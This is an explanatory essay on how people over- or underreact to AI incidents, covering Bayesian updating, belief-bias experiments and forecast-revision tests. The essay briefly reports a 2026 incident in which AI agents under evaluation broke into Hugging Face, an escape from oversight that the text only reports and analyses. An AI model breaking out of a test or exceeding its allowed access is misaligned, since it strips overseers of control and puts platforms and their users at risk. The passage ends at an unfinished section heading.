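# Overreaction and Underreaction in AI Risk Judgments after Salient Incidents

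## What counts as overreacting or underreacting to an AI incident?

A person overreacts to new evidence by changing an estimate more than the evidence warrants, and underreacts by changing it less. Psychologists and economists have studied both errors for decades, mostly with coloured balls drawn from bags, sports bets and stock prices, where a researcher can calculate the correct change or at least check the outcome. Judgments about the risks of artificial intelligence are a newer subject of study. Much of the public evidence about those risks comes from incidents in which an AI system does something harmful or alarming and the press reports it. People may then revise their view of the danger.

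In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents undergoing a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and informed people disagreed about how much they had learned from it. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone who works at an AI safety organisation recalls having put the probability of doom at 5 to 15% and scoffed at the idea that an AI would break out of a laboratory during an evaluation. After the incident, the writer regarded serious loss of control as the default path unless society responds. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* that "None of this is conceptually new or surprising". In a follow-up, *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander found it hard to "inhabit the worldview of people who updated on this".

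Two people who react differently to the same news may both have responded correctly, and a little probability theory shows how.

### How evidence changes a probability

A subjective probability, or credence, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident a person is in a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two rules that most Bayesians accept. First, credences must obey the laws of probability. Second, when a person learns something, they must drop every possibility it rules out and scale up their credences in the rest proportionally. The probability before this update is the prior, and the probability after it is the posterior.

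For a single claim there is a convenient short form. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) connects the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

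Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, then hears of an incident that is three times as likely if AI will cause one as if it won't. The odds of a catastrophe rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25%.

The same evidence should move people by different amounts depending on where they start. With a likelihood ratio of 3, someone who starts at 1% should end just under 3%, someone at 50% should end at 75%, and someone at 90% should end at about 96%. The change in percentage points is therefore a poor measure of how strongly someone has responded. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, mentions a study in which AI sceptics considered an escalating series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did over $10 billion of damage. The sceptics would have raised their estimate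 from 0.10% to 0.25%, which the discussion treats as a sign of inertia. But that multiplies the odds by 2.5, which would take a person from 10% to about 22%. The sceptics may still have been underreacting, but the small change in percentage points doesn't show that they were. To show it, one would have to argue that such a series of disasters is much more than 2.5 times as probable in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't.

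The same arithmetic explains why Alexander's view did not move. Bayes' theorem implies that the posterior can never exceed the prior divided by the probability the person had given to the evidence. Someone who had thought an incident of this sort 95% probable, and catastrophe 10% probable, could rise to 10.5% at most. The Forum writer had found the idea ridiculous, so no such ceiling applied. Surprise allows a large change but does not require one, because an event that is equally improbable whether the claim is true or false should change nothing. If the Forum writer made a mistake, it may have been scoffing at the idea before July. Alexander has some record to support "I expected this," which is easy to write after the fact. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped to write, had argued that training on task success would give AI systems goals of roughly this kind.

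A single incident can also provide evidence in both directions. In Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?*, the economist Tyler Cowen gave one reason for more worry after an attack, which was that it came sooner and was more dramatic than expected. He also gave two reasons for less, since a Chinese model seemed to have done well in defence and the attack seemed to have harmed nobody. Cowen called the net effect "indeterminate". Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten that the Chinese model had only analysed the records after the attack had succeeded. Alexander also argued that a mild beginning is about as likely whether or not worse is coming, since the first cloud at the edge of a hurricane brings light rain. The second argument seems mostly right but slightly overstated. If rogue AI systems tended to do great damage at once, a harmless first case would be less probable, so the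 lack of harm should slightly reduce worry, with a likelihood ratio a little below 1.

### The two errors, defined

Economists define both errors by comparing a person's updated belief with the prior and the Bayesian posterior. In *The Perils of Overreaction* (von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024), a person overreacts by moving from the prior past the Bayesian posterior, and underreacts by moving toward it but stopping short. In the example above, the prior is 10% and the correct posterior is 25%. Someone who moves to 40% has overreacted, while someone who moves to 15%, a third of the correct distance, has underreacted. Someone who drops to 8% has done neither, because they moved in the wrong direction.

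The size of a change in a risk estimate doesn't by itself show whether someone overreacted or underreacted, because the right size depends on the strength of the evidence. A move from 10% to 25% is exactly right for a likelihood ratio of 3, too large for a ratio of 1.5, and too small for a ratio of 10.

The definition has to use the prior of the person being judged. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer show why in a simple case with two possible states of the world and two possible signals. If an observer judges someone by the observer's own prior, and the two priors differ, that person will always appear to overreact to one of the signals, even if they apply Bayes' rule correctly. This happens often in arguments about AI incidents. Someone who puts the risk at 1% sees another person go from 50% to 75% and thinks they are panicking, when the two may agree entirely about how strong the evidence is.

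In the same paper, an adversary who knows how people update their beliefs can design bets on which an overreacting person's expected loss has no limit, but cannot make a person who underreacts to every signal lose on average. This is weak support for staying calm about AI, because the result assumes that people can refuse every bet and be no worse off. Someone facing a hazard doesn't have that option, since doing nothing can itself do great harm.

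### What a person should expect to believe later

There is a further condition on rational estimates, and it concerns changes that have not happened yet. People who respond correctly to evidence cannot expect, on average, to hold a different estimate in future from the one they hold now. If they did, they should adopt the later estimate at once. As a formula:

p(now) = E[p(later)]

Here E is the average over everything the person thinks might happen, weighted by probability. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale, a term for a fair game. In *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) derive the property in two lines from the law of total probability.

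The person at 10% might give a serious AI incident in the coming year a probability of 30% if the catastrophe claim is true and 10% if it is false, which is the likelihood ratio of 3 from before. The overall probability of an incident is then 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 12%. If an incident happens, the person's estimate should rise to 25%. If the year passes without one, it should fall to just under 8%. The weighted average of the two estimates is 0.12 × 25% + 0.88 × 7.95%, or 10%, the same as the starting estimate.

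People forget that anyone who would become more worried after an AI incident has to become a little less worried after a year without one. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates this error with the witch trials observed by the confessor Friedrich Spee, in which a woman was considered guilty whether she fled or stayed. People make the same error about AI when they treat a dramatic incident as proof of danger and a calm year as proof that the systems are hiding it.

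The martingale property allows rises and falls in confidence to have different probabilities. Metodiev and colleagues describe an analyst who has seen five successes in a row and assigns 84% probability to the hypothesis that the underlying chance of success is not one half. A sixth success, which the analyst thinks 80% probable, would add about 6 percentage points. A failure, at 20%, would subtract about 24. The analyst can rationally consider a rise in confidence more likely than a fall because the fall would be four times as large. For the same reason, one upward jump after one incident is not evidence of overreaction.

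### Probability, worry, attention and support for action

All of this applies to probabilities, and a good deal of what people call a reaction to an incident isn't one. At least four different things can move:

- the estimated probability of harm;
- worry, which is a feeling;
- attention, meaning the time and space that people and the press give to the subject;
- support for action, such as regulation or a slowdown.

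Bayes' rule directly sets a standard only for the first. Any of them can overshoot while another does not change.

The Forum writer's post reports a risk estimate, fear and views on regulation separately. The estimate of 5 to 15% was already very high for an event that might kill billions of people, but the writer became afraid only with the incident. The writer already supported outside regulation of AI companies and became more confident in that view afterwards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly called the attack the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". Astral Codex Ten found this baffling in someone who had read the literature on AI risk. It is easier to understand if mainly his feelings changed, since people can believe a risk is high for years without feeling afraid.

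Estimates of risk and support for action can even move in opposite directions. After the incident, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing The Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Alexander, who had been unmoved by the attack itself, agreed with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo that the letter raised humanity's chance of survival by a single-digit number of percentage points. A survey of people like him could have found more support for a slowdown and a lower estimated risk in the same week, without anyone being inconsistent. Support also depends on a measure's drawbacks and whether others would join in, so it can rise while the estimated risk stays the same.

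Attention to an AI incident can surge again even when the AI has done nothing new. Platformer, a technology newsletter, described the attack as having "roared back to life" weeks later, when researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, published a 91-page investigation. The investigation contained new evidence, so the renewed interest had a basis, but the headlines followed its publication, weeks after the agents had done everything it described. Attention still matters to beliefs. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) models it as a separate step that comes before any updating and distorts what follows.

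The phrase "warning shot" suffers from the same mixture. The research group AI Impacts has collected competing definitions, one of which is a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk by making people more concerned about the next one. That definition includes the public's response. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* objects that it is circular in practice, since people promise to believe in a risk once an event has convinced them of it. It is better to define a warning shot by its evidence, as an incident that does limited harm but shows that much greater harm of the same kind is possible. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, uses the term in about this sense for the Hugging Face attack in *'Warning shots' for AI*. This definition allows for warning shots that people ignore, which the first one rules out.

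### Why AI risk is a hard case

In laboratory experiments, the correct belief is easy to calculate. Ba and colleagues give the example of an asset that is equally likely to be good or bad, where a good one has a 70% chance of rising in price and a bad one 30%. After a rise, the correct probability that the asset is good is 70%, and the error in any other answer can be measured. Nobody can supply the equivalent probabilities for an AI incident. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) point out in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that outside the laboratory, both people's beliefs and the correct beliefs are often unobservable. They worked around this by using market data, including more than 5 million transactions on over 20,000 sporting events, all of which had a final result.

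Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe can't be checked for calibration. Forecasters are calibrated if their probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about one in five of the events to which they give 20% happen. A weather forecaster can check this within a few months, but a catastrophe would happen only once and might leave nobody to check the forecasts. The years without one fit an estimate of 1% for the century about as well as an estimate of 20%. This matters because the definitions of overreaction and underreaction take the prior as given. A person with an absurd prior can update on every piece of news perfectly, commit neither error, and still be badly wrong for a long time. Philosophers also haven't settled which priors are absurd. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians also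 require it to be free of bias.

The incidents are also few, and the technology changes between them. OpenAI described the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack as an internal research prototype that it never meant to release and has since deactivated. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research suspected that some of the models involved had received no alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend. If so, the attack is weak evidence about whether such training works, though it may be strong evidence about how models behave without it. The next incident will probably involve a different model under different safeguards. Two AI incidents a year apart are closer to single draws from two different bags than to the draws in the classic experiments, where every ball comes from the same bag and a second draw adds to what the first one taught.

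## Why do people overreact to some evidence and underreact to other evidence?

When researchers draw coloured balls from a bag and ask people which bag they came from, most people underreact to the evidence. Studies of investors, households and professional forecasters more often find overreaction. Ba and colleagues quote reviews of both literatures, and each review describes the error found in its own field as the usual one. Researchers' explanations for the difference lead to different predictions about how people will react to an AI incident.

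### Striking evidence and reliable evidence

The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky gave one of the older explanations in 1992. They distinguished the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it looks, from its weight, meaning how reliable it is. A glowing job reference from someone who met the candidate once has high strength but low weight. They argued that people form an impression from the strength and then adjust it too little for the weight. If so, people would overreact to a striking result from a small sample and underreact to an unremarkable result from a large one.

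Coin tosses show how the two combine. Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time and nobody knows which side. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is therefore

number of tosses × (share of heads − share of tails) × log 1.5

The number of tosses is the weight of the evidence, and the difference between the shares of heads and tails is its strength. Three heads in three tosses and ten heads in seventeen are equally good evidence, because heads lead by three in both cases. Both should raise a person's confidence that the coin favors heads from 50% to 77%, but the run of three looks far more convincing.

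Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had earlier described availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The habit often works, since common things are usually easier to remember. But ease of recall also depends on how vivid and recent an event was and how much the press covered it. A week of headlines about one AI incident makes it easier to recall but doesn't make such incidents more common. Dangers that have produced no memorable example tend to seem rarer than they are.

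### A rough guess at how strong the news is

Augenblick and colleagues start from the observation that people usually know which way news should move their beliefs, but not how far. For example, most people understand that praise from a manager raises their chance of promotion, but few could say by how much.

Their measure of signal strength is the size of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Despite the name, it covers both of Griffin and Tversky's properties. Bayes' rule then becomes an addition:

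log posterior odds = log prior odds ± signal strength

In the model, people can tell whether evidence supports a claim or counts against it, but they have to guess how strong it is. Their guesses are right on average but noisy. Because they know this, they settle on a strength between their guess and what they expect for that kind of evidence. They therefore treat weak evidence as stronger than it is and strong evidence as weaker than it is. Someone with no idea how strong the evidence was would treat all of it as moderately strong.

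None of this requires panic or stupidity. In one version of the model, people apply Bayes' rule correctly to a blurred reading of the evidence, and on average they end up with

perceived strength = k × (true strength)^β

where β lies between 0 and 1. The lower β is, the less people notice differences in strength.

To estimate k and β, the researchers recruited 500 people online in March 2021. A computer picked a green or a purple deck with equal probability. One deck had more diamonds, and the other had more spades in the same proportion. Participants saw the suit of one card and stated the probability of each deck, and their accuracy affected their chance of winning a $100 bonus. The researchers varied the strength of the evidence across 16 levels, from decks in which the more common suit made up barely more than half the cards to decks in which it made up 95%. The decks held 337 or 1,665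 cards, which made the arithmetic awkward.

With the weakest signals, participants acted as if the evidence were more than twice as strong as it was. With the strongest, they acted as if it were about two-thirds as strong. The error changed sign where the commoner suit made up 64% of the deck, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. The estimates were 0.88 for k and 0.76 for β. For someone who starts at 10%, these numbers imply the following:

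| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Correct new estimate | Estimate implied by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10.9% | 11.4% |
| 1.8 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 25% | 22% |
| 20 | 69% | 46% |

The overreaction in the top row is only half a percentage point, but weak evidence arrives far more often than strong evidence, so small errors can add up.

The result also helps explain why the earlier bag experiments nearly always found underreaction. A survey of 21 papers with similar designs found none that tested a single signal weaker than 60%. In the card experiment, participants made smaller errors in both directions if they scored higher on a test of careful reasoning or had already played several rounds. Augenblick and colleagues also let participants buy cards before guessing. Most bought at least one card even when it was too uninformative to be worth the price, and 81% bought too few of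 the most informative cards. People who follow AI news may make the same mistake by reading many small stories and skipping the long investigation.

Card decks are artificial, so the researchers also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as a hypothetical game went on. A basket in the first quarter is weak evidence of who will win, while one late in the fourth can decide the game. The fans overreacted in the first quarter and underreacted in the fourth, with the average error switching from overreaction to underreaction in the third.

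Betting and financial markets showed much the same pattern. Bayesian beliefs should move, on average, only as much as uncertainty falls, and the researchers used this as their benchmark. On the betting exchange Betfair, prices in all five sports moved too much early in matches and too little later on. The researchers also studied options on the S&P 500 share index from 1996 to 2018, which are in effect bets on where the index will stand on a fixed date. Months before that date, daily news moved the implied probabilities back and forth but barely reduced uncertainty. About ten days before it, they began to move too little. This is good evidence that the pattern holds when real money is at stake, though it's less direct than the card experiment because prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, and the researchers had to use time to the result as a stand-in for the strength of the news.

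Most news about whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century resembles news about the level of the index months from now. A single day's story is usually weak evidence about an outcome decades away, so the model predicts that people will overreact to it. But the model applies only when people notice the evidence and agree on its direction, and AI news often fails to meet these conditions. Many weak signals about AI never reach the public. When people are unsure of the evidence's direction, Augenblick and colleagues expect them to stay near their prior and underreact. Tyler Cowen was in that position after the Hugging Face incident, in which he found reasons for both more worry and less.

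### Attention to the most fitting explanation

A noisy reading of strength explains people's reactions well when there are only two possibilities, but Ba and colleagues found that it fails when there are more. In their experiments, participants saw a ball drawn from one of several bags with known mixtures of red and blue, then estimated the probability that it came from each bag. With two equally likely bags, people generally underreacted, as usual. With three, most overreacted, and both the share who overreacted and the size of the error kept growing as the number of bags increased to eleven.

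Ba and colleagues explain this as a two-stage process. People can't keep many possibilities in mind at once, so they first focus on the one that best fits what they have just seen, which makes them respond too much. They then process the evidence imprecisely, which makes them respond too little. Imprecision has the larger effect when there are only two possibilities, so people underreact, but with more than two the narrowed focus outweighs it and they overreact.

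Suppose an asset is equally likely to be any of five types, whose chances of rising in price are 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. After one rise, the probability that the asset is the best type should go from 20% to 28%. The best type is also the most "representative" of a rise, meaning it produces rises more often than the others. In the model, the extra attention has the same effect as counting the evidence more than once. Someone who counted the rise twice, and made no other error, would put the probability of the best type at 36%.

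The attention stage has direct support. The researchers tracked what participants looked at and found that they looked overwhelmingly at the most representative bag. When the researchers restricted participants' attention further, overreaction increased. When they changed the task so that attention fell on a bag more or less at random, people underreacted on average. Imprecision alone accounted for almost all the predictable variation in answers to simple problems. In complex problems, it accounted for only 36%, while the two stages together accounted for 92%.

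Questions about the future of AI have many possible answers between "no serious harm" and "extinction". When an agent breaks out of a test, the incident fits the worst outcome most closely, so people may focus on that outcome, give it too much probability, and neglect the moderate ones. The same narrow focus can produce underreaction when the evidence best fits a moderate outcome.

Even with only two bags, participants' reactions also depended on what they expected. They overreacted when a ball favored the bag they had thought less likely. When it favored the bag they had thought more likely, they underreacted and sometimes changed their estimates in the wrong direction. Scott Alexander's refusal to update after the Hugging Face incident is close to what Bayes' rule requires of someone who expected it, but this kind of underreaction would look the same to an observer.

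Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues (2025) found that participants misread 19% of the signals that contradicted their priors, and behaved as if they had missed 28% of all signals. A committed sceptic might therefore read an alarming incident as reassuring, whereas the surprise effect would make the sceptic overreact. People also differ considerably, so an average can hide opposite mistakes. Gonzalez-Fernandez (2024), in *Belief Bias Identification*, tested for a wide range of updating errors in one experiment and found all of them, with certain errors tending to occur together in the same person.

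*Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) is the most recent attempt to unify these results. In its model, the strength of a signal depends on several features of the situation, and people adjust too little for the features they neglect. When they neglect a single feature, they show the familiar pattern of overreacting to weak signals and underreacting to strong ones. When they neglect several, insensitivity to one feature can make them too sensitive to another, so they may overreact to both weak and strong signals. After an AI incident, people might neglect whether the safeguards were on, how many test runs passed without trouble, or whether the model resembles those in public use. A reader who notices only how dramatic the incident was might overreact even if it is strong evidence.

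### Judging the cause and forecasting the next event

The wording of a question can change whether people overreact or underreact. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, told participants about a firm that was either good or bad. A good firm's share price grew by 100 a month on average, and a bad firm's by 0, with random variation around both. After seeing one month's growth, participants gave the probability that the firm was good in one part of the experiment and forecast the next month's growth in another.

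The two answers should be the same number. Someone who thinks the firm has a 70% chance of being good should expect growth of 70 (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0). But participants underreacted in 61% of their judgments of the firm and overreacted in 24%. When they forecast its growth, they underreacted in 40% of their answers and overreacted in 54%.

The shortcuts people took explain most of the gap. When they judged the firm, their most common response was to leave the estimate unchanged, which they did in 30% of answers. This fell to 22% when they made forecasts. In another 20% of forecasts they answered 100 after good news or 0 after bad, as if they were now certain which type of firm it was. In 12% they repeated the growth figure they had just seen. Showing participants their own earlier probabilities while they made the forecasts hardly changed the gap, so the arithmetic was not the obstacle. The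 researchers think people choose whichever number on the page looks most like the answer they are asked for. Participants used the shortcuts that lead to overreaction less often when they estimated growth in a past month.

The AI versions of the two tasks are easy to confuse. "Do current training methods produce systems that will escape human control?" is about an underlying state, while "Will there be another serious AI incident in the next year?" calls for a forecast. After the same incident, one person could revise the first answer too little and the second too much. Two accurate polls could then appear to contradict each other because they asked different questions. Fan similarly argued in Carnegie Mellon University's *Economists Examine How People Infer, Revise Beliefs in Face of New Information* that researchers have to know how people picture a problem before they can understand the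 bias. In the experiment, though, the participants knew exactly how the firm's quality produced its growth. Nobody has that knowledge about AI, so the size of the gap may not carry over.

### First-time risks and familiar ones

A shocking incident, unlike the cards and bags, is something many people had never thought of. In *Virgin Versus Experienced Risks*, Kousky, Pratt and Zeckhauser (2010) distinguish "virgin" risks, which have never happened and which nobody is thinking about, from "experienced" risks, which have happened and which people know about. They conjecture that people overestimate the chance of a repeat after a virgin risk occurs, but revise their estimates too little when an experienced risk occurs again.

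One example is an event that nobody had considered, after which a rational person would raise its probability from 0.01% to 1%, but people might raise it to 5%. The rational change multiplies the odds by about 100, while the change to 5% multiplies them by more than 500. A very large reaction is therefore correct in this case, but people can still overreact.

One proposed reason people react more strongly to a first occurrence than to later ones is availability. The first occurrence gives them an example that is easy to recall, while the third adds little. Another proposed reason is that people treat the step from zero to a small risk as much larger than an equal step between two risks above zero. For example, most people would pay more to remove the only bullet from a six-chamber revolver than to remove one of two, although each removal cuts the chance of death by about 17 percentage points.

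Kousky and colleagues think people overestimate how much they already know about familiar risks. If a system is well understood and has plenty of records, another event should change estimates little. But for a disaster that happens about once a century, even thousands of years of records would be barely enough to estimate the rate accurately, assuming the rate stayed constant. When the risk is changing, a new event should often change estimates substantially. AI is an extreme case because there have been few incidents and the technology is changing.

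This is hard to apply to individuals. Someone who had never considered a risk has no prior to update from and will probably reconstruct one badly. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of Gurkha raids on the British in the early 1800s. Those who knew how the conflict had ended gave that outcome a much higher probability than those who did not. After an AI incident, some people who say they had always expected it will be misremembering.

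Kousky and colleagues present this as a conjecture, supported mainly by a study of house prices around one flood. The distinction is still useful for AI because the same incident can fall into different categories for different people. An AI breaking out of a test was a virgin risk for most of the public. For people who had read about AI safety, it was what Kousky and colleagues call a "contemplated" risk, one that people recognise but that has not yet happened. Their conjecture doesn't cover contemplated risks.

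### Irrelevant details in a story

People mostly learn of AI incidents through stories, which mix evidence with details that are not evidence. Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Yourself* that such details can make readers' judgments less extreme.

The researchers gave 379 participants at the University of Siena a problem with two equally likely answers and ten rounds of clues. One group read about a series of thefts with two suspects. Each round had a 45% chance of a clue against the guilty suspect, a 30% chance of a clue against the innocent one, and a 25% chance of a detail that pointed to neither. Participants knew these odds, so they could tell which details were irrelevant. A second group read the same story but saw a message saying there was no new clue whenever the first group would have seen an irrelevant detail. A third group had the same problem with coloured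 balls.

When an irrelevant detail appeared, participants changed their estimates 76% of the time, although they should not have changed them at all. The figure was 64% with the balls and 62% with the message. In the story with irrelevant details, many of the changes moved estimates back towards 50%, even for people who had built up a strong case against one suspect. The details seem to have cancelled some of the evidence people had already gathered. In a simulation based on these results, people who saw the details also needed more clues before they were confident enough to act.

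A long article full of incidental details about the engineers and the office could therefore lead readers to give less weight to what they had learned from earlier reports. It is less clear which way their estimates of AI risk would move. With two equally likely suspects, 50% is the obvious way to express ignorance. Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% would become more worried if their estimate moved towards 50%, but it might move back towards their own starting estimate instead.

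### Predictions for AI incidents

The entries below compare the accounts on three kinds of AI news: a vivid first incident, the tenth similar incident, and a slow run of technical reports that each add a little evidence of danger. None of the researchers tested these cases, so the entries are inferences from their work.

| Account | Vivid first incident | Tenth similar incident | Slow run of technical reports |
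|---|---|---|---|
| Strength and weight | Overreaction, because one case looks extreme | Underreaction, because it adds weight but not strength | Underreaction, because no report looks extreme |
| Availability | Overreaction | Little change, since examples already come to mind | Underreaction, because nothing is memorable |
| Signal strength (Augenblick and colleagues) | Overreaction if the likelihood ratio is below about 1.8, underreaction if it is above | Slight overreaction if it adds little new evidence | Overreaction to each report that people read |
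| Attention (Ba and colleagues) | Overreaction among people it surprised | Underreaction, because people expect it | Underreaction if the reports best fit a middling outcome |
| Judging or forecasting (Fan and colleagues) | Overreaction about further incidents, underreaction about the underlying danger | The same split | The same split |
| Novelty (Kousky and colleagues) | Overreaction if people had never considered it | Underreaction | No clear prediction |

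The findings conflict most sharply over a first incident that really is strong evidence. In the example from Kousky and colleagues, the correct estimate is 1% and people say 5%. The formula from the card experiment, applied to the same evidence, gives about 0.17%. This evidence is much stronger than any that Augenblick and colleagues tested, but the formula clearly points to underreaction where Kousky and colleagues describe overreaction. Overreaction seems more likely among people whom the incident surprised. A card from a known deck can't astonish anyone, and Ba and colleagues found overreaction to surprising evidence even in a simple two-bag problem. For specialists who had long expected such an incident, underreaction is at least as likely.

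The disagreement about the tenth incident is partly about how much people should learn from it. If the same AI model fails in the same way under the same conditions, the tenth failure is weak evidence of anything new, and Augenblick and colleagues' model implies that people will make slightly too much of it. If the failures continue in newer AI models with better safeguards, the tenth may be strong evidence that the safeguards don't work. People who treat it as more of the same would then underreact, as Kousky and colleagues expect. A poll that showed no change after the tenth incident could therefore mean either that people were underreacting or that they were right not to change their minds.

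The effect of technical reports depends on how people read them. Suppose ten independent reports each have a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Together they should move someone from 10% to about 22%. On the card experiment's figures, a person who updated after each report would overreact slightly each time and finish near 33%. A person who read a single summary of all ten, and judged their combined strength correctly apart from the usual shading, would finish near 21%. Augenblick and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions depend on how one divides up the evidence. The person with the summary would probably move even less, because participants in the card experiment gave three cards less weight than one card carrying the same total evidence, although fatigue may have contributed, since they always saw the three cards later in the session. Most of the public reads neither the reports nor the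 summary and would stay at 10%. The same ten reports could therefore produce overreaction among specialists who follow every paper and underreaction in nearly everyone else.

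## How do economists detect beliefs that move too much or too little?

Economists who study investors and professional forecasters usually can't calculate the right answer, as researchers can in experiments with cards and bags, so they look for predictable mistakes. People who use all their evidence correctly will still often be wrong, but nobody can predict in which direction. If forecasts that have just gone up usually turn out to be too high, the forecasters overreacted to whatever made them raise their forecasts.

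### Prices that reverse and prices that drift

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn. If investors overreact to bad news, the price should fall too far and later recover. If they underreact, the price should keep falling for a while as they absorb the news.

De Bondt and Thaler (1985), in *Does the Stock Market Overreact?*, looked for recoveries in half a century of prices on the New York Stock Exchange. Every third December from 1932 to 1977, they picked out the 35 shares that had done best over the previous three years and the 35 that had done worst, then followed both groups for another three years. On average, the past losers beat the market by 19.6%, while the past winners fell 5.0% behind it. Most of this gap appeared in the second and third years. It was larger when the initial gains and losses were more extreme, as one would expect if investors had overreacted.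 Shares picked on a single year's performance showed no reversal.

The usual sign of underreaction is a drift in prices after companies report their earnings. When a company announces unexpectedly high profits, its share price tends to jump and then keep rising for weeks or months, even though the report was public from the first day. If investors had absorbed the whole report at once, they would have had no reason to keep bidding the price up. Markets can show both drift and reversal, because drift follows single pieces of news and lasts up to about a year, while reversal follows several years of good or bad results.

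The economist Eugene Fama objected that researchers can call a return too high only by comparing it with a model of a fair return, so tests of this kind always test the model too. Investors demand higher returns for holding riskier shares, and companies that have lost much of their value may well be risky. A large gain in their shares could therefore mean that investors had been too gloomy, or that the researcher's model understated the risk.

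De Bondt and Thaler partly answered this by showing that past losers were safer than past winners on the standard measure of risk, which is how strongly a share moves with the whole market. But that measure may be wrong, and most of the losers' lead came in January, when investors have no obvious reason to correct their mistakes. The losers beat the market by 8.1%, 5.6% and 4.0% in the three Januaries after they were picked. Jegadeesh and Titman (1993) thought this left it unclear whether overreaction was the cause. *Measuring Abnormal Performance* (1991) still found past losers ahead by 5 to 10% a year after adjusting for market risk and company size. It also found reversals in the short periods around earnings announcements, and risk is a poor explanation for gains that arrive just as investors learn the facts. The reversal looks real, and overreaction is probably part of the cause.

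Asset prices are of little use for studying beliefs about an AI catastrophe. No asset could pay its owner after the worst outcomes, and an AI company's share price after an incident mostly reflects expected sales, lawsuits and regulation. In surveys, people state their forecasts directly, so the researcher doesn't need a model of fair returns to infer beliefs from prices.

### Forecast errors and revisions

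Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, proposed what has become the main test for surveys. It compares how far a forecast moved with how wrong it then turned out to be:

outcome − forecast = a + b × revision + error

The forecast here is the new one, and the revision is the new forecast minus the old one. The number a measures any constant tendency to guess too low or too high, and the last term is luck. The researcher collects many forecasts and finds the values of a and b that fit them best, a procedure called regression.

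Suppose a forecaster expects 20 serious AI incidents next year, reads some news, and raises the forecast to 30, but 35 occur. The revision was +10 and the outcome was 5 above the new forecast, so the forecaster made two-thirds of the necessary change. If this were typical, b would be 0.5, meaning that each revision of 10 should have been 5 larger. A positive b is therefore a sign of underreaction. This also applies to downward revisions. If a forecaster goes from 30 to 20 and 15 incidents occur, the revision is −10 and the gap between the outcome and the new forecast is −5, so the gap divided by the revision is again 0.5.

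If only 26 incidents had occurred that year, the forecaster's upward revision of 10 would have left the forecast 4 too high. A b of −0.4 would fit this pattern, and a negative b is a sign of overreaction. When b is zero, revisions are about the right size on average.

One case can't show any of this, because the outcome also depends on luck. The problem is worse for probabilities because the event either happens or doesn't, so someone who raises a probability from 20% to 30% will be off by either 70 or 30 points. But if they make the same revision for 100 unrelated events and 35 of them happen, they have underreacted by the same amount as in the first example.

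*Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) reports that the published version of Coibion and Gorodnichenko's work found a b of 1.2 for forecasts of US inflation. The average across 13 economic variables was close to 0.7. A b of 1.2 means that the forecast should have moved 2.2 times as far as it did, so it made only about 45% of the right move. With a b of 0.7, it made about 59%.

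These figures are for the consensus forecast, which is the average across forecasters. Coibion and Gorodnichenko did not conclude that the forecasters were irrational, because each forecaster has imperfect information and is right to discount it. Averaging the forecasts largely cancels out the individual flaws in that information, so the group as a whole had better evidence than any one member had. The consensus therefore looks too cautious even if every forecaster was as cautious as they should have been.

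Testing whether individual forecasters are rational requires running the regression on their own forecasts. Bordalo and colleagues did this with two surveys of professional forecasters, each with about 40 participants at a time. The surveys provided 22 series of forecasts, some going back to 1968, for output, inflation, unemployment, interest rates and other variables about a year ahead. The coefficient b was positive in 17 of the 22 series for the consensus but negative in 14 for individuals, and in 12 of those 14 the result was unlikely to be due to chance.

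| US variable | b for the consensus | b for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Total output in current prices | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| State and local government spending | 0.63 | −0.43 |
| Interest rate on ten-year government bonds | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.82 | 0.34 |

In the first two rows, individuals overreacted while their average underreacted. Unemployment and short-term interest rates were among the exceptions, with individuals underreacting too. Economists disagree about whether individuals generally overreact. Jeff Fuhrer, an economist, studied individual answers from surveys of professionals and households, including one of the two surveys that Bordalo and colleagues used, and found that people significantly underreacted to new information.

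### How a group can underreact when its members overreact

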